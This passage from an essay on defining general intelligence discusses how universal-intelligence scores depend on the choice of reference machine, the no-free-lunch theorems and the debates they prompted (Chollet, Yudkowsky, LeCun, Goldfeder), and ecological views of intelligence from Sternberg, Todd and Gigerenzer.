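A tester could try to exclude rigged machines by allowing only those with short translators to and from some ordinary machine. Leike and Hutter trace the first half of this idea to Hutter's 2005 book on AIXI. The hope is that a machine that is easy to describe can't give a very complicated environment a very short program.

The rigged machines with large biases toward one environment always need only a few extra bits to run ordinary programs. Hibbard's machine needs eight in the example above, and the machine behind the dogmatic prior needs about seven when ε is 0.01. The restriction therefore has to apply to translation in the other direction, where an ordinary machine imitates a rigged one. An ordinary machine needs a description of the favoured environment to imitate Hibbard's machine, and a description of the favoured policy to imitate a dogmatic machine.

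A limit of 100 bits, for example, would exclude a machine rigged for chess if chess takes 1,000 bits to describe. It would also exclude a machine rigged for the actual world if that world takes a long program to describe, and the two definitions of intelligence would then differ again. The machine that makes all agents equal would usually be excluded too, because it needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs, and m might be in the thousands.

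A limit on the translator's length might not exclude a dogmatic machine that favours "do nothing", because that policy is very short and the machine's translator could be fairly short too. A much stricter limit would exclude more of these machines, but even a 10-bit translator allows a large change in the weights.

Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that the requirement just moves the choice to the machine that the tester starts from. A pair of machines has the same two translators whichever one the tester starts from, so if the limit excludes Hibbard's machine for a tester who starts from an ordinary one, it also excludes the ordinary machine for a tester who starts from Hibbard's. The requirement is useful for people who already agree on a sensible machine, but it can't justify their choice of it.

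### The search for a natural machine

Most people would call the rigged machines unnatural. Müller tried to formalize this intuition in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. On an ordinary machine, a string of a million random bits has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). If we alter the machine so that the one-bit program "0" prints the string, and every other program starts with a 1 and otherwise runs as before, the string's probability becomes at least 1/2. The first answer seems much better than the second, but both machines are universal, and the usual theory gives no reason to prefer either one.

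Müller noticed that the two machines aren't equally easy to imitate. The altered machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs the million-bit string to imitate the altered one. Perhaps unnatural machines are those that other machines rarely imitate by chance.

Müller imagined feeding random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine may begin to behave like a different universal machine, so the bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would measure how natural the machines were, and they wouldn't depend on where the walk began. A tester could then average over all machines, using the shares as weights, without choosing a reference machine.

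Unfortunately, the walk never settles into a stable distribution over machines. Müller built an endless chain of universal machines, each of which imitates a slightly modified copy of itself with high probability, and compared it to a computer virus. The chance of moving on to the next machine is 1/2 for the first, 3/4 for the second, 7/8 for the third and so on. Multiplying these together shows that a walk that enters the chain has at least about a 29% chance of following it forever.

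The walk does settle down for some restricted sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set. Müller also gives a more general reason to expect failure. Renaming the machines' outputs by a computable rule, such as swapping every 0 with a 1, produces a new set of machines that imitate one another exactly as the originals did, so a method based only on imitation can't distinguish the two sets. The same problem arises in describing a box of gas, where listing the particles' positions before their velocities may give a description of different complexity than listing the velocities first. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

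That conclusion seems right for methods that use only the mathematics of computation, but it doesn't rule out choosing a machine on other grounds. In the shorter 2009 version of the paper, Hibbard recommends basing the machine on an ordinary programming language, and Legg and Hutter suggest limiting the number of states and symbols it can have. If everyone adopted the same convention, they could compare scores, but that wouldn't show that its weights are the right ones for measuring intelligence. Programming languages also reflect what people wanted to program, so basing the machine on one already gives the actual world some influence over the score.

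### Symmetric machines

A more modest approach is to look for properties that any good machine should have, even if more than one machine has them. The best-developed example is symmetry, from *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021). The paper allows negative rewards, so values run from −1 to 1, and pairs every environment with a mirror image that reverses the sign of each reward. A machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its mirror image.

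Any universal machine can be made symmetric by starting every program with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, where NEG reverses the sign of the rewards. On such a machine, an agent that ignores its rewards scores 0, because its score in each environment cancels its score in the version with reversed rewards, which has the same weight.

Symmetry deals with some of the worst cases. The policy of doing nothing scores 0, so it can come close to the top only if every agent scores close to 0 or below. The environment in which the first action leads to heaven or hell has a mirror image in which the same action has the opposite result. If nothing beforehand reveals which of the two the agent is in, the gains and losses cancel for every agent.

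But the keywords work on any machine, including Hibbard's. The favoured environment and its mirror image then each get a quarter of the weight, and everything else still gets less than ε. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric machine on which one environment and its mirror image dominate the score. They use it to show that it may be impossible to compute whether an agent's score is positive or negative.

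Suppose the favoured pair is chess and a version of chess that rewards losing, and an early reward or punishment reveals which game it is. Deep Blue would try to win both, because it chooses moves based only on the position on the board, so its score would be near 0. A chess program that read its rewards and could also lose on purpose would score close to 1/2, even though it could do nothing except play chess. Symmetry therefore favours agents that respond to rewards, but it doesn't require them to be general.

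Alexander and Hutter call symmetry natural and reasonable, but not an absolute law. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adds some support by proving that a weak and a strong version of the symmetry requirement are equivalent. It also says that intrinsically desirable properties of a universal machine remain elusive.

Alexander and Hutter are less troubled by the dependence on the machine than Leike and Hutter were. They suggest it could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence, and a tester could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess is easy to program. This is a reasonable way to use the formula, but it gives up Legg and Hutter's aim of a single definition.

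### Averaging over machines

Recent papers still disagree about how arbitrary the prior is. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the warning that a bad universal prior, such as the dogmatic prior, can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI's optimality as the basis for a quantitative definition of intelligence, and says that its prior is "not an arbitrary choice" because it follows from first principles. That is a fair description of the halving rule, but not of the choice of reference machine. Results by Hibbard and by Leike and Hutter show that this choice can determine the ranking.

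If no single machine is right, a tester might average over all of them. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) examines this idea for predicting sequences by giving every universal machine some weight and mixing their priors accordingly. The mixture is the same kind of prior that a single universal machine provides, and every such prior can be written as a mixture. Averaging therefore doesn't remove the choice, because someone still has to decide how much weight each machine gets.

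Young's method has an advantage when there are data to learn from. After each observed sequence, it shifts weight toward the machines that gave that sequence a higher probability. As the dataset grows, the average prediction error approaches that of the process that generated the data, so the initial weights matter less. Something similar might work for scoring agents, if the tester had many examples of the environments that matter. If those examples came from the actual world, the prior would increasingly favour environments like ours.

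*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) argues for starting from the world instead, because the score depends on the choice of reference machine. It calls such measures "highly subjective" because they treat intelligence as a property of software, which acts on the world only through an interpreter. It argues that success and failure are decided objectively in the environment. Focusing on the environment would avoid arguments about program lengths, but the tester would still have to choose the environment and the goals.

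## What the no-free-lunch theorems show about general intelligence

To avoid favouring any environment, a tester might give them all equal weight, which is possible only if the set is finite. Every method can then end up with exactly the same score. Results like this are called no-free-lunch theorems, because a method can do better on some problems only by doing worse on others. Some prominent AI researchers have concluded from these theorems that general intelligence is impossible.

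### Why every predictor gets half the answers right

Suppose a program has been trained on some examples labelled 0 or 1 and must predict the labels of three new ones. There are eight possible sets of answers. If nothing links the new examples to the old ones, all eight fit the data equally well, so each gets a weight of 1/8.

The table compares two predictors. One always guesses 1. The other receives the correct label after each guess, and guesses whichever label has been more common among the new examples so far, or 1 if there is a tie.

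| Right answers | Correct guesses by "always 1" | Correct guesses by "follow the majority" |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 3 |
| 110 | 2 | 2 |
| 101 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other predictor would also average 1.5. Whatever labels it has seen, the next label is 1 in half of the remaining possibilities and 0 in the other half, so every guess has an even chance of being right. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) generalize this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With k possible labels and u unseen examples, there are k^u ways to complete the data, and each label is right for a given example in exactly 1/k of them.

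David Wolpert published a theorem of this kind in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) summarises it as showing that every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all problems with two labels. Programmers often choose a learning method by cross-validation, in which they hold back some data and keep the method that predicts it best. According to Finadium's *"No Free Lunch" algos*, a summary of a later paper by Wolpert, keeping the method that predicts the held-back data worst would work just as well without assumptions about the problems.

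### Wolpert and Macready's theorem

The best-known version concerns search rather than prediction. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) studies algorithms that search for the highest value of an unknown function by trying one input at a time, as a drug company might test different mixtures of chemicals. It proves that any advantage an algorithm has on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on another.

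The theorem assumes that there are finitely many inputs and possible values, that no algorithm tries the same input twice, and that every function is equally likely. It also assumes that performance depends only on the values the algorithm has found and the order in which it found them, not on how long it spent computing. Under these assumptions, all algorithms have the same average performance. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) points out that an algorithm that always heads uphill would take as long, on average, to find the maximum as one that always heads downhill.

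The functions don't all have to be equally likely. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, it takes two tries on average to find it, whatever order you open them in. But if it is never in the third box and is equally likely to be in either of the others, opening the boxes in the order 1, 2, 3 takes 1.5 tries on average, and the order 3, 2, 1 takes 2.5.

The difference is that the set of all three possibilities is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling which input goes with which output in any function in the set gives another function in the set. When the prize is never in the third box, some shuffles give functions outside the set. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2001 proof by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley that, when all the functions in a set are equally likely, algorithms tie on every measure of performance exactly when the set is closed under permutation. In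 2004, Igel and Toussaint extended this to functions that are not all equally likely. Algorithms then tie exactly when every function is as likely as each of its shuffled versions. Algorithms could therefore still tie if problems with one prize were ten times as common as problems with two.

The theorem holds only under a very demanding condition. Shuffling the altitudes on a map, for example, would scatter the mountaintops at random, and the theorem requires the shuffled map to be as likely as the real one. An algorithm that heads uphill works because nearby points tend to have similar altitudes, so it has an advantage if smooth landscapes are more likely than scrambled ones.

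### Hibbard's version for agents

An agent's actions can change its environment, so a theorem about searching a fixed function doesn't apply to agents. Hibbard proved a version that does. Each environment is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Its current state and the agent's action determine the next state, the observation and the reward. All machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and no machine returns to an earlier state. Every agent's score is then the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1, every agent scores 0.5.

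The proof groups environments that are identical except for the reward one action earns in one state. The agent can reach that state only once, so it behaves the same way in all these environments until it gets there. If it then takes that action, each possible reward is equally likely. This is true for every state and action, so nothing the agent has learned can raise its average.

The no-free-lunch result depends on the ban on repeated states. If states can repeat, an agent can use what it learns, and some agents then do better on average than others even when all environments have equal weight. For example, there are four possible environments with a single state and two buttons, where each button either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0. With equal weights, an agent that presses buttons at random averages 0.5 per round. An agent that stays with a button that gives 1 and switches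 after a 0 gets totals of 10, 10, 9 and 0 over ten rounds in the four environments, an average of 0.725 per round.

Hibbard concludes that a measure of intelligence should not give all environments equal weight. The theorem might seem to apply to us because, Hibbard argues, the second law of thermodynamics prevents the real universe from ever repeating a state exactly. But people can learn without exact repetition because new situations resemble old ones, so a useful measure has to favour environments in which the past helps to predict the future.

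### How much a universal prior helps

Universal intelligence gives simpler environments more weight, so it doesn't meet the conditions of these theorems. Suppose there are a million boxes and one prize. A very short program can describe a world where the prize is in the first box, but for most boxes the program has to include the box's number, which takes about 20 bits. Shuffling the boxes turns one of these worlds into another, so all search strategies would do equally well on average only if these worlds had equal weight. But each extra bit halves a world's weight, so the world with the prize in the first box gets much more weight than most of the others.

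Everitt and colleagues use this argument to prove that some search algorithms do better than others under a universal prior, once there are enough inputs. The number needed depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter built a universal machine on which all agents score the same if only a fixed number of steps count, so the halving rule doesn't guarantee a difference between agents in every setting.

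The advantage is also limited. Under a universal prior, the average number of tries needed to find the maximum grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whichever algorithm you use. The main reason is that some problems are simple to describe but hard to solve. In a needle-in-a-haystack problem, one input has the value 1 and all the others have the value 0. Each failed try rules out only one position, so with a million equally likely positions the search takes about 500,000 tries on average. Describing the problem takes only about 20 bits plus a small constant, while a typical function that assigns 0 or 1 to a million inputs takes about a million bits. The prior therefore gives these problems enough weight to keep the average search long.

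Everitt and colleagues also show that every computable algorithm has a simple problem on which it does as badly as possible. A program can find this problem by simulating the algorithm on every function and picking the one that gives the worst result. That program need only be slightly longer than the algorithm.

They warn against reading too much into these limits. For an algorithm of 100 bits, the guaranteed share of inputs it must try could be as small as about 2^(−100). Two algorithms could also obey the rule and still differ greatly, for example if one has to try half of the inputs and the other only a thousandth. The results do show that a preference for simplicity helps less with searching than with predicting, because a searcher, like an agent, learns only about what it tries.

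### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, used the theorem in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", to argue against the idea that an AI could rapidly improve itself until it far surpassed people. He claimed that "general" intelligence doesn't exist, because no algorithm can beat random chance across all possible problems, and that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem. In his view, humans are specialised in the problem of being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses.

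The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but thinks it has no bearing on the actual world. If every sequence of coin flips were equally likely, seeing a thousand heads in a row wouldn't help you predict the next flip. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, but ours isn't like that. Yudkowsky also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and said that using it to argue about the limits of AI "is not a promising sign".

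Yudkowsky illustrates the point with Laplace's rule of succession, a method for predicting a coin that may be biased. The rule starts by assuming that the coin's true frequency of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After M heads and N tails, it assigns a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) to heads on the next flip.

| Heads so far | Tails so far | Chance of heads by Laplace's rule | Chance of heads if all sequences are equally likely |
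|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 0 | 5/6, or about 0.83 | 1/2 |
| 150 | 75 | 151/227, or about 0.67 | 1/2 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,001/1,002, or about 0.999 | 1/2 |

If 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails in the earlier example, Laplace's assumption gives the eight sets of answers unequal weights. The chance of three heads is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and the chance of three tails is the same. Each of the six mixed sequences has a chance of 1/12. With these weights, the predictor that follows the majority gets 1.83 guesses right on average instead of 1.5. "Always heads" still gets 1.5, and a predictor that always guesses the opposite of the majority follower gets 1.17. The predictors no longer tie, even though the assumption favours neither heads nor tails.

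Yudkowsky then orders four predictors from least to most general. The least general always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal if the coin lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule does nearly as well on that coin after a couple of hundred flips, and it can learn any other frequency too. A person is more general still, because they can notice a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, while Laplace's rule would learn only that a third of the flips are heads. The most general is Solomonoff induction, which can learn any pattern that a short program could produce.

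A more general method does a little worse in a patternless world, but Yudkowsky considers this disadvantage small. Suppose a coin lands heads exactly 100 times in 200 flips. A predictor that always says fifty-fifty gives the actual sequence about 11 times the probability that Laplace's rule, the more general method, gives it. But if the coin lands heads 150 times, Laplace's rule gives the actual sequence about 18 billion times the probability that the fifty-fifty predictor does.

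### What Solomonoff induction guarantees

Ray Solomonoff proposed this method in 1964, and AIXI uses the same idea to form its beliefs. In its simplest form, the predictor considers every program that could be generating the data and weights each by the halving rule. It discards the programs whose output doesn't match the data so far, then combines the remaining programs' predictions of what comes next according to their weights.

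Suppose 16 coin flips have alternated between heads and tails, starting with heads. A program that repeats this pattern forever might take 10 bits. A program that repeats it eight times and then switches to all tails also has to specify when to switch, so it might take 20 bits. The first program then has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so the predictor assigns a high probability to heads on the next flip.

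Ebtekar and colleagues describe a guarantee for this kind of mixture. If a program has a weight of 1/1,024, the mixture gives the actual data at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the program gives them, however long the data are. Over a million flips, the penalty per flip is negligible. The predictor therefore does almost as well as any short program, without anyone having to choose the right program in advance.

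But no computer can run Solomonoff induction, for much the same reason that no program can calculate K. The guarantee also depends on letting the predictor give probabilities. If it has to say just "heads" or "tails", it is wrong every time on the sequence in which each outcome is the opposite of its prediction. On that sequence, either "always heads" or "always tails" would be right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues don't expect to see such a sequence in nature, since no program can compute it. Still, even the most general predictor does worse than a very crude one in some environments.

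### What is left of Chollet's argument

Yudkowsky seems right to reply that the theorem doesn't rule out general intelligence in the actual world, but he concedes that generality is relative to some set of problems. He calls a predictor more general if it does well in more environments "of the sort that the real world is liable to generate", and describes human intelligence as suited to a problem class that may be very broad. This is a version of the averaging definition in which the actual world determines the weights. Chollet could accept most of it, and by 2019 he was proposing a measure of intelligence explicitly relative to a range of tasks.

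They still disagree about how much specialisation limits an agent. Chollet suggests that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, because the brain comes with built-in expectations about hands, eyes and a mouth. Yudkowsky replies that built-in expectations may be only a head start. Suppose Laplace's rule begins as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails. Its first prediction is 73/100, the same as that of the predictor stuck at 0.73. But if the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the rule's estimate falls to about 0.13 after 1,000 flips and 0.08 after 10,000. How specialised an agent is at the start therefore doesn't show how much it can learn. Yudkowsky leaves open which kind of predictor the brain's control of the body resembles, and adds that people have learned to drive cars and fly planes, which evolution didn't prepare them for.

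*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes an argument similar to Chollet's but more formal. It argues that calling a system generally intelligent has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, their probabilities, how to score them, and what resources the system may use. Legg and Hutter could agree with most of this, since their formula specifies everything except the resources.

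Majumdar also proves that a tiny change in how likely the tasks are can make a system stop counting as generally intelligent, if the change brings in tasks that the system fails. This is a much bigger problem for a yes-or-no definition with a pass mark than for an average. If scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the probability moves to different tasks, the average can't change by more than 0.01, but that could be enough to make a system that was barely above the pass mark fail.

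### Whether real problems are simple

Yudkowsky took it as obvious that our world has patterns. Goldblum and colleagues tested how far real data are from the random data that the theorem assumes. They used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets, which is almost never possible if the labels are random. This worked for two image collections and most of the data tables they tried. For the image collections, they could rule out random labels with extremely high confidence.

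Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a network built for one kind of data could work on another. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks into a small picture, with one pixel per entry. Networks designed for photographs still learned to predict the labels well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. They attribute this almost entirely to the networks' preference for simple solutions.

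Language models seem to share that preference. The researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured how likely GPT-3, an early large language model, was to produce them. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly. Untrained versions of the smaller GPT-2, with random settings, also produced simple sequences more often than chance, so the preference doesn't come only from training text.

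Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in arguments about whether AI needs a separate method for each problem. A program could even choose the method itself. They calculate that if it picked the best of 100 million models using 20,000 test examples, the model's error rates on new examples and on the test would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of each other. This calculation assumes that the new examples come from the same source as the test examples, while Wolpert's theorem covers the case where nothing connects them.

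These experiments are good evidence that one method can work on many of the problems people care about. They are weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because people mostly collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that low complexity matters, but ask "low complexity relative to what, and why?" In their example, an unknown function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18 maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it maps 0 to 0. But as with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, many rules fit the data. Here there are about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Someone with a different language for describing functions might not agree that the obvious rule, which leaves every number unchanged, is the simplest.

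Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the theorem also applies to the argument that simple answers will keep working because they have worked in the past. If every series of problems is equally likely, past success with simple answers is no evidence that they will work on the next problem. Evolution doesn't avoid the difficulty either. Imagine a population in which every possible function is equally common, and each day a creature survives only if its function gives the right answer for one number. Every creature that survives three days has been right three times, but if the fourth day brings a new number, only one in 19 of them will survive, the same fraction as without the first three days of selection. The survivors do better than that only if some functions were already more common in the original population.

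Their own solution replaces absolute simplicity with simplicity relative to the information a predictor can access, such as its own code, the software on its computer and everything on the internet. They propose a form of Solomonoff induction that favours short programs that can draw on all of this information. They prove that a rival can do much better only if it already contains information about the answers that the predictor can't get. For example, a program that included next year's sports results would predict them better, but nobody knows how to write one.

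This answer is more careful than an appeal to simplicity, but it guarantees only that no available method would predict the world much better, not that anyone will predict it well. It covers prediction rather than action, and it assumes unlimited computing power. It also makes the prior depend on what people already know, so weights chosen this way would change as people learned more about the actual world. For example, the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, is easy to describe today but would have been hard to describe in 1960.

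### Limits on memory and time

The argument over whether general intelligence exists became public again in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't remember enough positions to search far ahead.

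Demis Hassabis responded that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning, but said that a brain could in principle learn anything computable. On chess, he thought it more remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the 747.

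Neither example depends on the no-free-lunch theorem. LeCun's point about chess concerns memory and speed, and a computer with more of both plays better chess without having to get worse at anything else. The invention of chess shows that human abilities extend well beyond what evolution selected for, but not that they extend to everything.

LeCun also co-wrote the February 2026 paper in which Goldfeder and colleagues argue that AI should embrace specialisation. They state the theorem as the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem. They then "frame it differently", arguing that an agent with finite energy will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it spreads its energy over infinitely many, which would leave almost none for each task.

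The no-free-lunch theorem is separate from any argument about energy, because Wolpert and Macready count only how many inputs an algorithm tries. An algorithm with unlimited memory and time would still do no better on average than any other. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer specialists, since a specialist's average is the same as any other algorithm's when all problems have equal weight.

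The argument about energy, by contrast, could apply in a world full of patterns. Whether it does depends on how much the tasks have in common. A child who learns to add can add infinitely many pairs of numbers without setting aside energy for each pair. Even if the tasks have nothing in common, an agent could divide its energy unequally, spending half on the most important task, a quarter on the next and so on, so that every task gets some.

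Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but say that tasks can also interfere with one another. They cite AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what specialisation can achieve. They doubt that a system that folded both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either. This is plausible for two systems of the same size, but it is an engineering claim that experiments could overturn. Goldblum and colleagues describe the opposite trend, in which transformers take over tasks that used to need separate programs. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that some of these models specialise internally by sending different inputs to different parts of the network. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a single system.

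### Whether universal intelligence is feasible

Goldfeder and colleagues reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible" on the grounds that no agent with finite resources could have strong ability in all computable environments. But the definition doesn't require an agent to reach the top of the scale to count as intelligent. Universal intelligence is a measure, and it can be used to rank agents that are all far from the top, just as the kelvin scale is useful even though nobody can cool an object to absolute zero.

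Goldfeder and colleagues' version of the theorem isn't a problem for the definition either, because an agent can have the highest average performance without being the best at any particular problem. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this from the start.

Even an agent with finite resources could score close to the maximum by following Leike and Hutter's table of AIXI's actions. The table would be enormous, so the objection is fair about what engineers could build, but it doesn't show that the definition is incoherent or that the rankings are meaningless.

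Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal for the whole field of AI. Universal intelligence is a poor choice because engineers need to know whether they are making progress, and nobody can compute an agent's score. Goldfeder and colleagues raise this objection, which is stronger than the one about infeasibility, but it concerns how to test agents rather than what finite agents can do.

They instead propose the goal of *superhuman adaptable intelligence*. A system has it if it is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. One advantage is that a system doesn't have to be good at everything at once. Another is that systems aren't rewarded for tasks that nobody cares about.

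However, speed of learning gives a single ranking only if someone decides how much each task matters. If one system masters chess in an hour and surgery in a year, and another does the reverse, the comparison depends on the weights for chess and surgery. Goldfeder and colleagues say that tasks should count if they have "utility", which could mean economic value or whatever society agrees on, but they leave the choice to others. Once someone makes that choice, their measure is also a weighted average, of learning speed rather than reward. If all possible tasks had equal weight, the no-free-lunch theorem would apply to it as well, and no system would learn faster than any other on average. Goldfeder and colleagues avoid this result as Legg and Hutter do, by making some tasks count more than others.

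## Intelligence as success in the environment an agent occupies

Averaging over worlds or tasks requires deciding how much each one counts. The actual-world definition seems to avoid this decision, since under it an agent is scored only in the environment it occupies. But people who hold such views mean different things by success. Some count what an agent achieved, others what it was likely to achieve, and others how well its methods suit its surroundings.

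### What the agent achieved

The strictest version defines intelligence as the reward an agent actually collects. In the game with two fair coins, a player who guesses two heads and wins scores higher than a player who guesses one head on another toss and loses, although one head is the better bet. Luck counts in full because the score is calculated without probabilities. Calculating it requires a goal, a period over which to count reward, and a rule for deciding which results to credit to the agent rather than to the people and tools that helped it.

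Wakeling and Bak (2001), in *Intelligent systems in the context of surrounding environment*, come close to this version. They argue that every familiar measure of intelligence measures success in some context. A teacher who calls a pupil stupid is commenting on how the pupil handles schoolwork, and an IQ test measures success at logic problems. They conclude that nobody can say whether Albert Einstein or the polar explorer Ernest Shackleton was more intelligent. Each succeeded in the way of life he chose, and each probably lacked what the other's way of life required. A drawback of this view is that it can rank two physicists or two explorers but provides no common scale for comparing a physicist with an explorer.

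Sternberg's theory of successful intelligence, which judges people by their own goals in life, is less strict. *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2005) includes in the definition how people reach those goals. They build on their strengths and correct or compensate for their weaknesses, they adapt to, shape and select environments, and they combine analytical, creative and practical abilities. Sternberg also expects an intelligent person to have moved a substantial distance toward their goals. But *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) requires people to achieve their goals only "to the extent possible", so someone who does everything right and still fails could still count as intelligent.

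To apply Sternberg's definition, an evaluator has to know a person's goals and assess whether they are worthwhile and form a coherent whole. Someone who wants to become a judge and someone who wants to become a novelist can both count as intelligent if their goals meet these conditions. Two evaluators could agree on everything a person has done and still disagree about whether the person's goals were worthwhile.

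People can also select their environments, which makes it harder to say which environment they occupy. Sternberg notes that some teachers are better at large lectures and others at small seminars. Suppose a poor lecturer switches to seminars and does well. Switching may have been the most intelligent thing the teacher did if the environment is their whole career, but if it is only the lecture hall, their success in seminars doesn't count. To give someone credit for choosing an environment, we have to assess them in a larger one that includes the alternatives.

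### What the agent was likely to achieve

A looser version uses the expected result, V(π, μ₀), instead of the actual one. "Always guess one head" then scores 0.5 with fair coins, however they land. The scorer now needs probabilities and has to decide which facts about the environment are fixed and which are a matter of chance.

Suppose a player guesses the colour of the top card in a shuffled pack. If the environment is "a shuffled pack", either guess has a value of 0.5. If the environment is this pack in its present order, and the top card is red, guessing red has a value of 1 and guessing black 0. The scorer averages over every order of the cards that the description of the environment leaves open, so a more complete description brings expected success closer to actual success.

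Expected success in one world usually includes an average over possibilities, but the weights come from a different source than in Legg and Hutter's average. People can study how often shuffling a deck puts a red card on top, whereas the weight of an environment in universal intelligence depends on the length of a program.

### How well the agent's methods fit

The loosest version concerns the match between an agent's methods and the structure of its surroundings. The psychologists Peter Todd and Gerd Gigerenzer call this match *ecological rationality*. Todd and Gigerenzer (2003) developed the idea from Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, which is about how people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and computing power. Some researchers took bounded rationality to mean finding the best solution within those limits, and others used the term for the errors people make. Todd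 and Gigerenzer prefer to treat rationality as a fit between the mind and the environment. Their standard is a natural one for judging intelligence in context, though they apply it to rationality and don't propose a definition of intelligence.

Bullock and Todd (1999) illustrate the fit between a method and its environment with a tin-opener, which works on ordinary tins but not on oil drums. Judging fit requires specifying the available methods, the features of the environment that matter, and what counts as a good result. Todd and Gigerenzer (2020), in *The Ecological Rationality of Situations*, describe the methods as an "adaptive toolbox" and explain people's behaviour by the tools they select for particular kinds of environment.

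One of these tools is the rule *take-the-best*. For example, to guess which of two cities has more homelessness, you start with the most reliable clue. If it favours one city, you choose that city and ignore the other clues. If it doesn't, you move on to the next most reliable clue. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method, instead uses past data to estimate a weight for every clue and then adds up the weighted clues.

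Regression is the more general method, because with the right weights it makes the same choices as take-the-best. If four yes-or-no clues have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, each clue outweighs all the later ones combined, so the city that take-the-best would choose always has the higher total. One might therefore expect regression to do at least as well as take-the-best.

In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared the methods on 20 real datasets, testing each on cases they hadn't used to fit it. Take-the-best chose correctly 71% of the time and regression 68%. Even a rule that gave every clue equal weight got 69%. Regression probably did worse because it has more numbers to estimate, and some of its estimates reflect accidents in the data. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue more generally that using less information and computation can improve accuracy.

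Take-the-best does well only in some environments. Lee and Zhang (2012), in *Evaluating the coherence of Take-the-best in structured environments*, explain that it relies on at least two regularities. The clues it checks first must be more important than the later ones, and they must be a good guide to what the later ones would show. Suppose instead that three independent clues each point to the right city 70% of the time. Take-the-best uses only one of them and is right 70% of the time, while a majority vote among all three is right 78% of the time.

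The result on real data is also modest. A lead of three percentage points shows that a simple rule can beat a more general method, but not that it usually will. The 71% is an average over 20 environments that researchers chose. Anyone scoring a whole agent by fit would face the same difficulty, because they would need to know how often the agent meets each kind of problem.

Sternberg has moved toward this version. In *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), he describes intelligence as an interaction between a person, a task and a situation, rather than a trait of the person. Someone careless about COVID-19 might be sensible in other situations, and someone who avoided infection might be bad at resolving conflicts. He suggests that the range of a person's responses under different conditions would reveal more than a test in one quiet room, and that no single number could capture that range. This may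 describe people accurately, but it gives up the single score that both formulas provide.

The evidence for this view is still limited. *The Ecological Transformation of Successful Intelligence* (2026) points out that if intelligence depends on context, the balance between analytical, creative and practical abilities should differ between environments. Researchers have hardly tested this, because most work on the theory has been done in formal education.

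### Adapting without succeeding

Wang's definition of intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources doesn't equate intelligence with success, although it sounds similar to the actual-world definition. Wang assumes that an intelligent system has finite computing power, has to respond in real time, and may face unforeseen tasks. No method can guarantee success under these conditions, so Wang looks at whether the system uses its experience and resources well.

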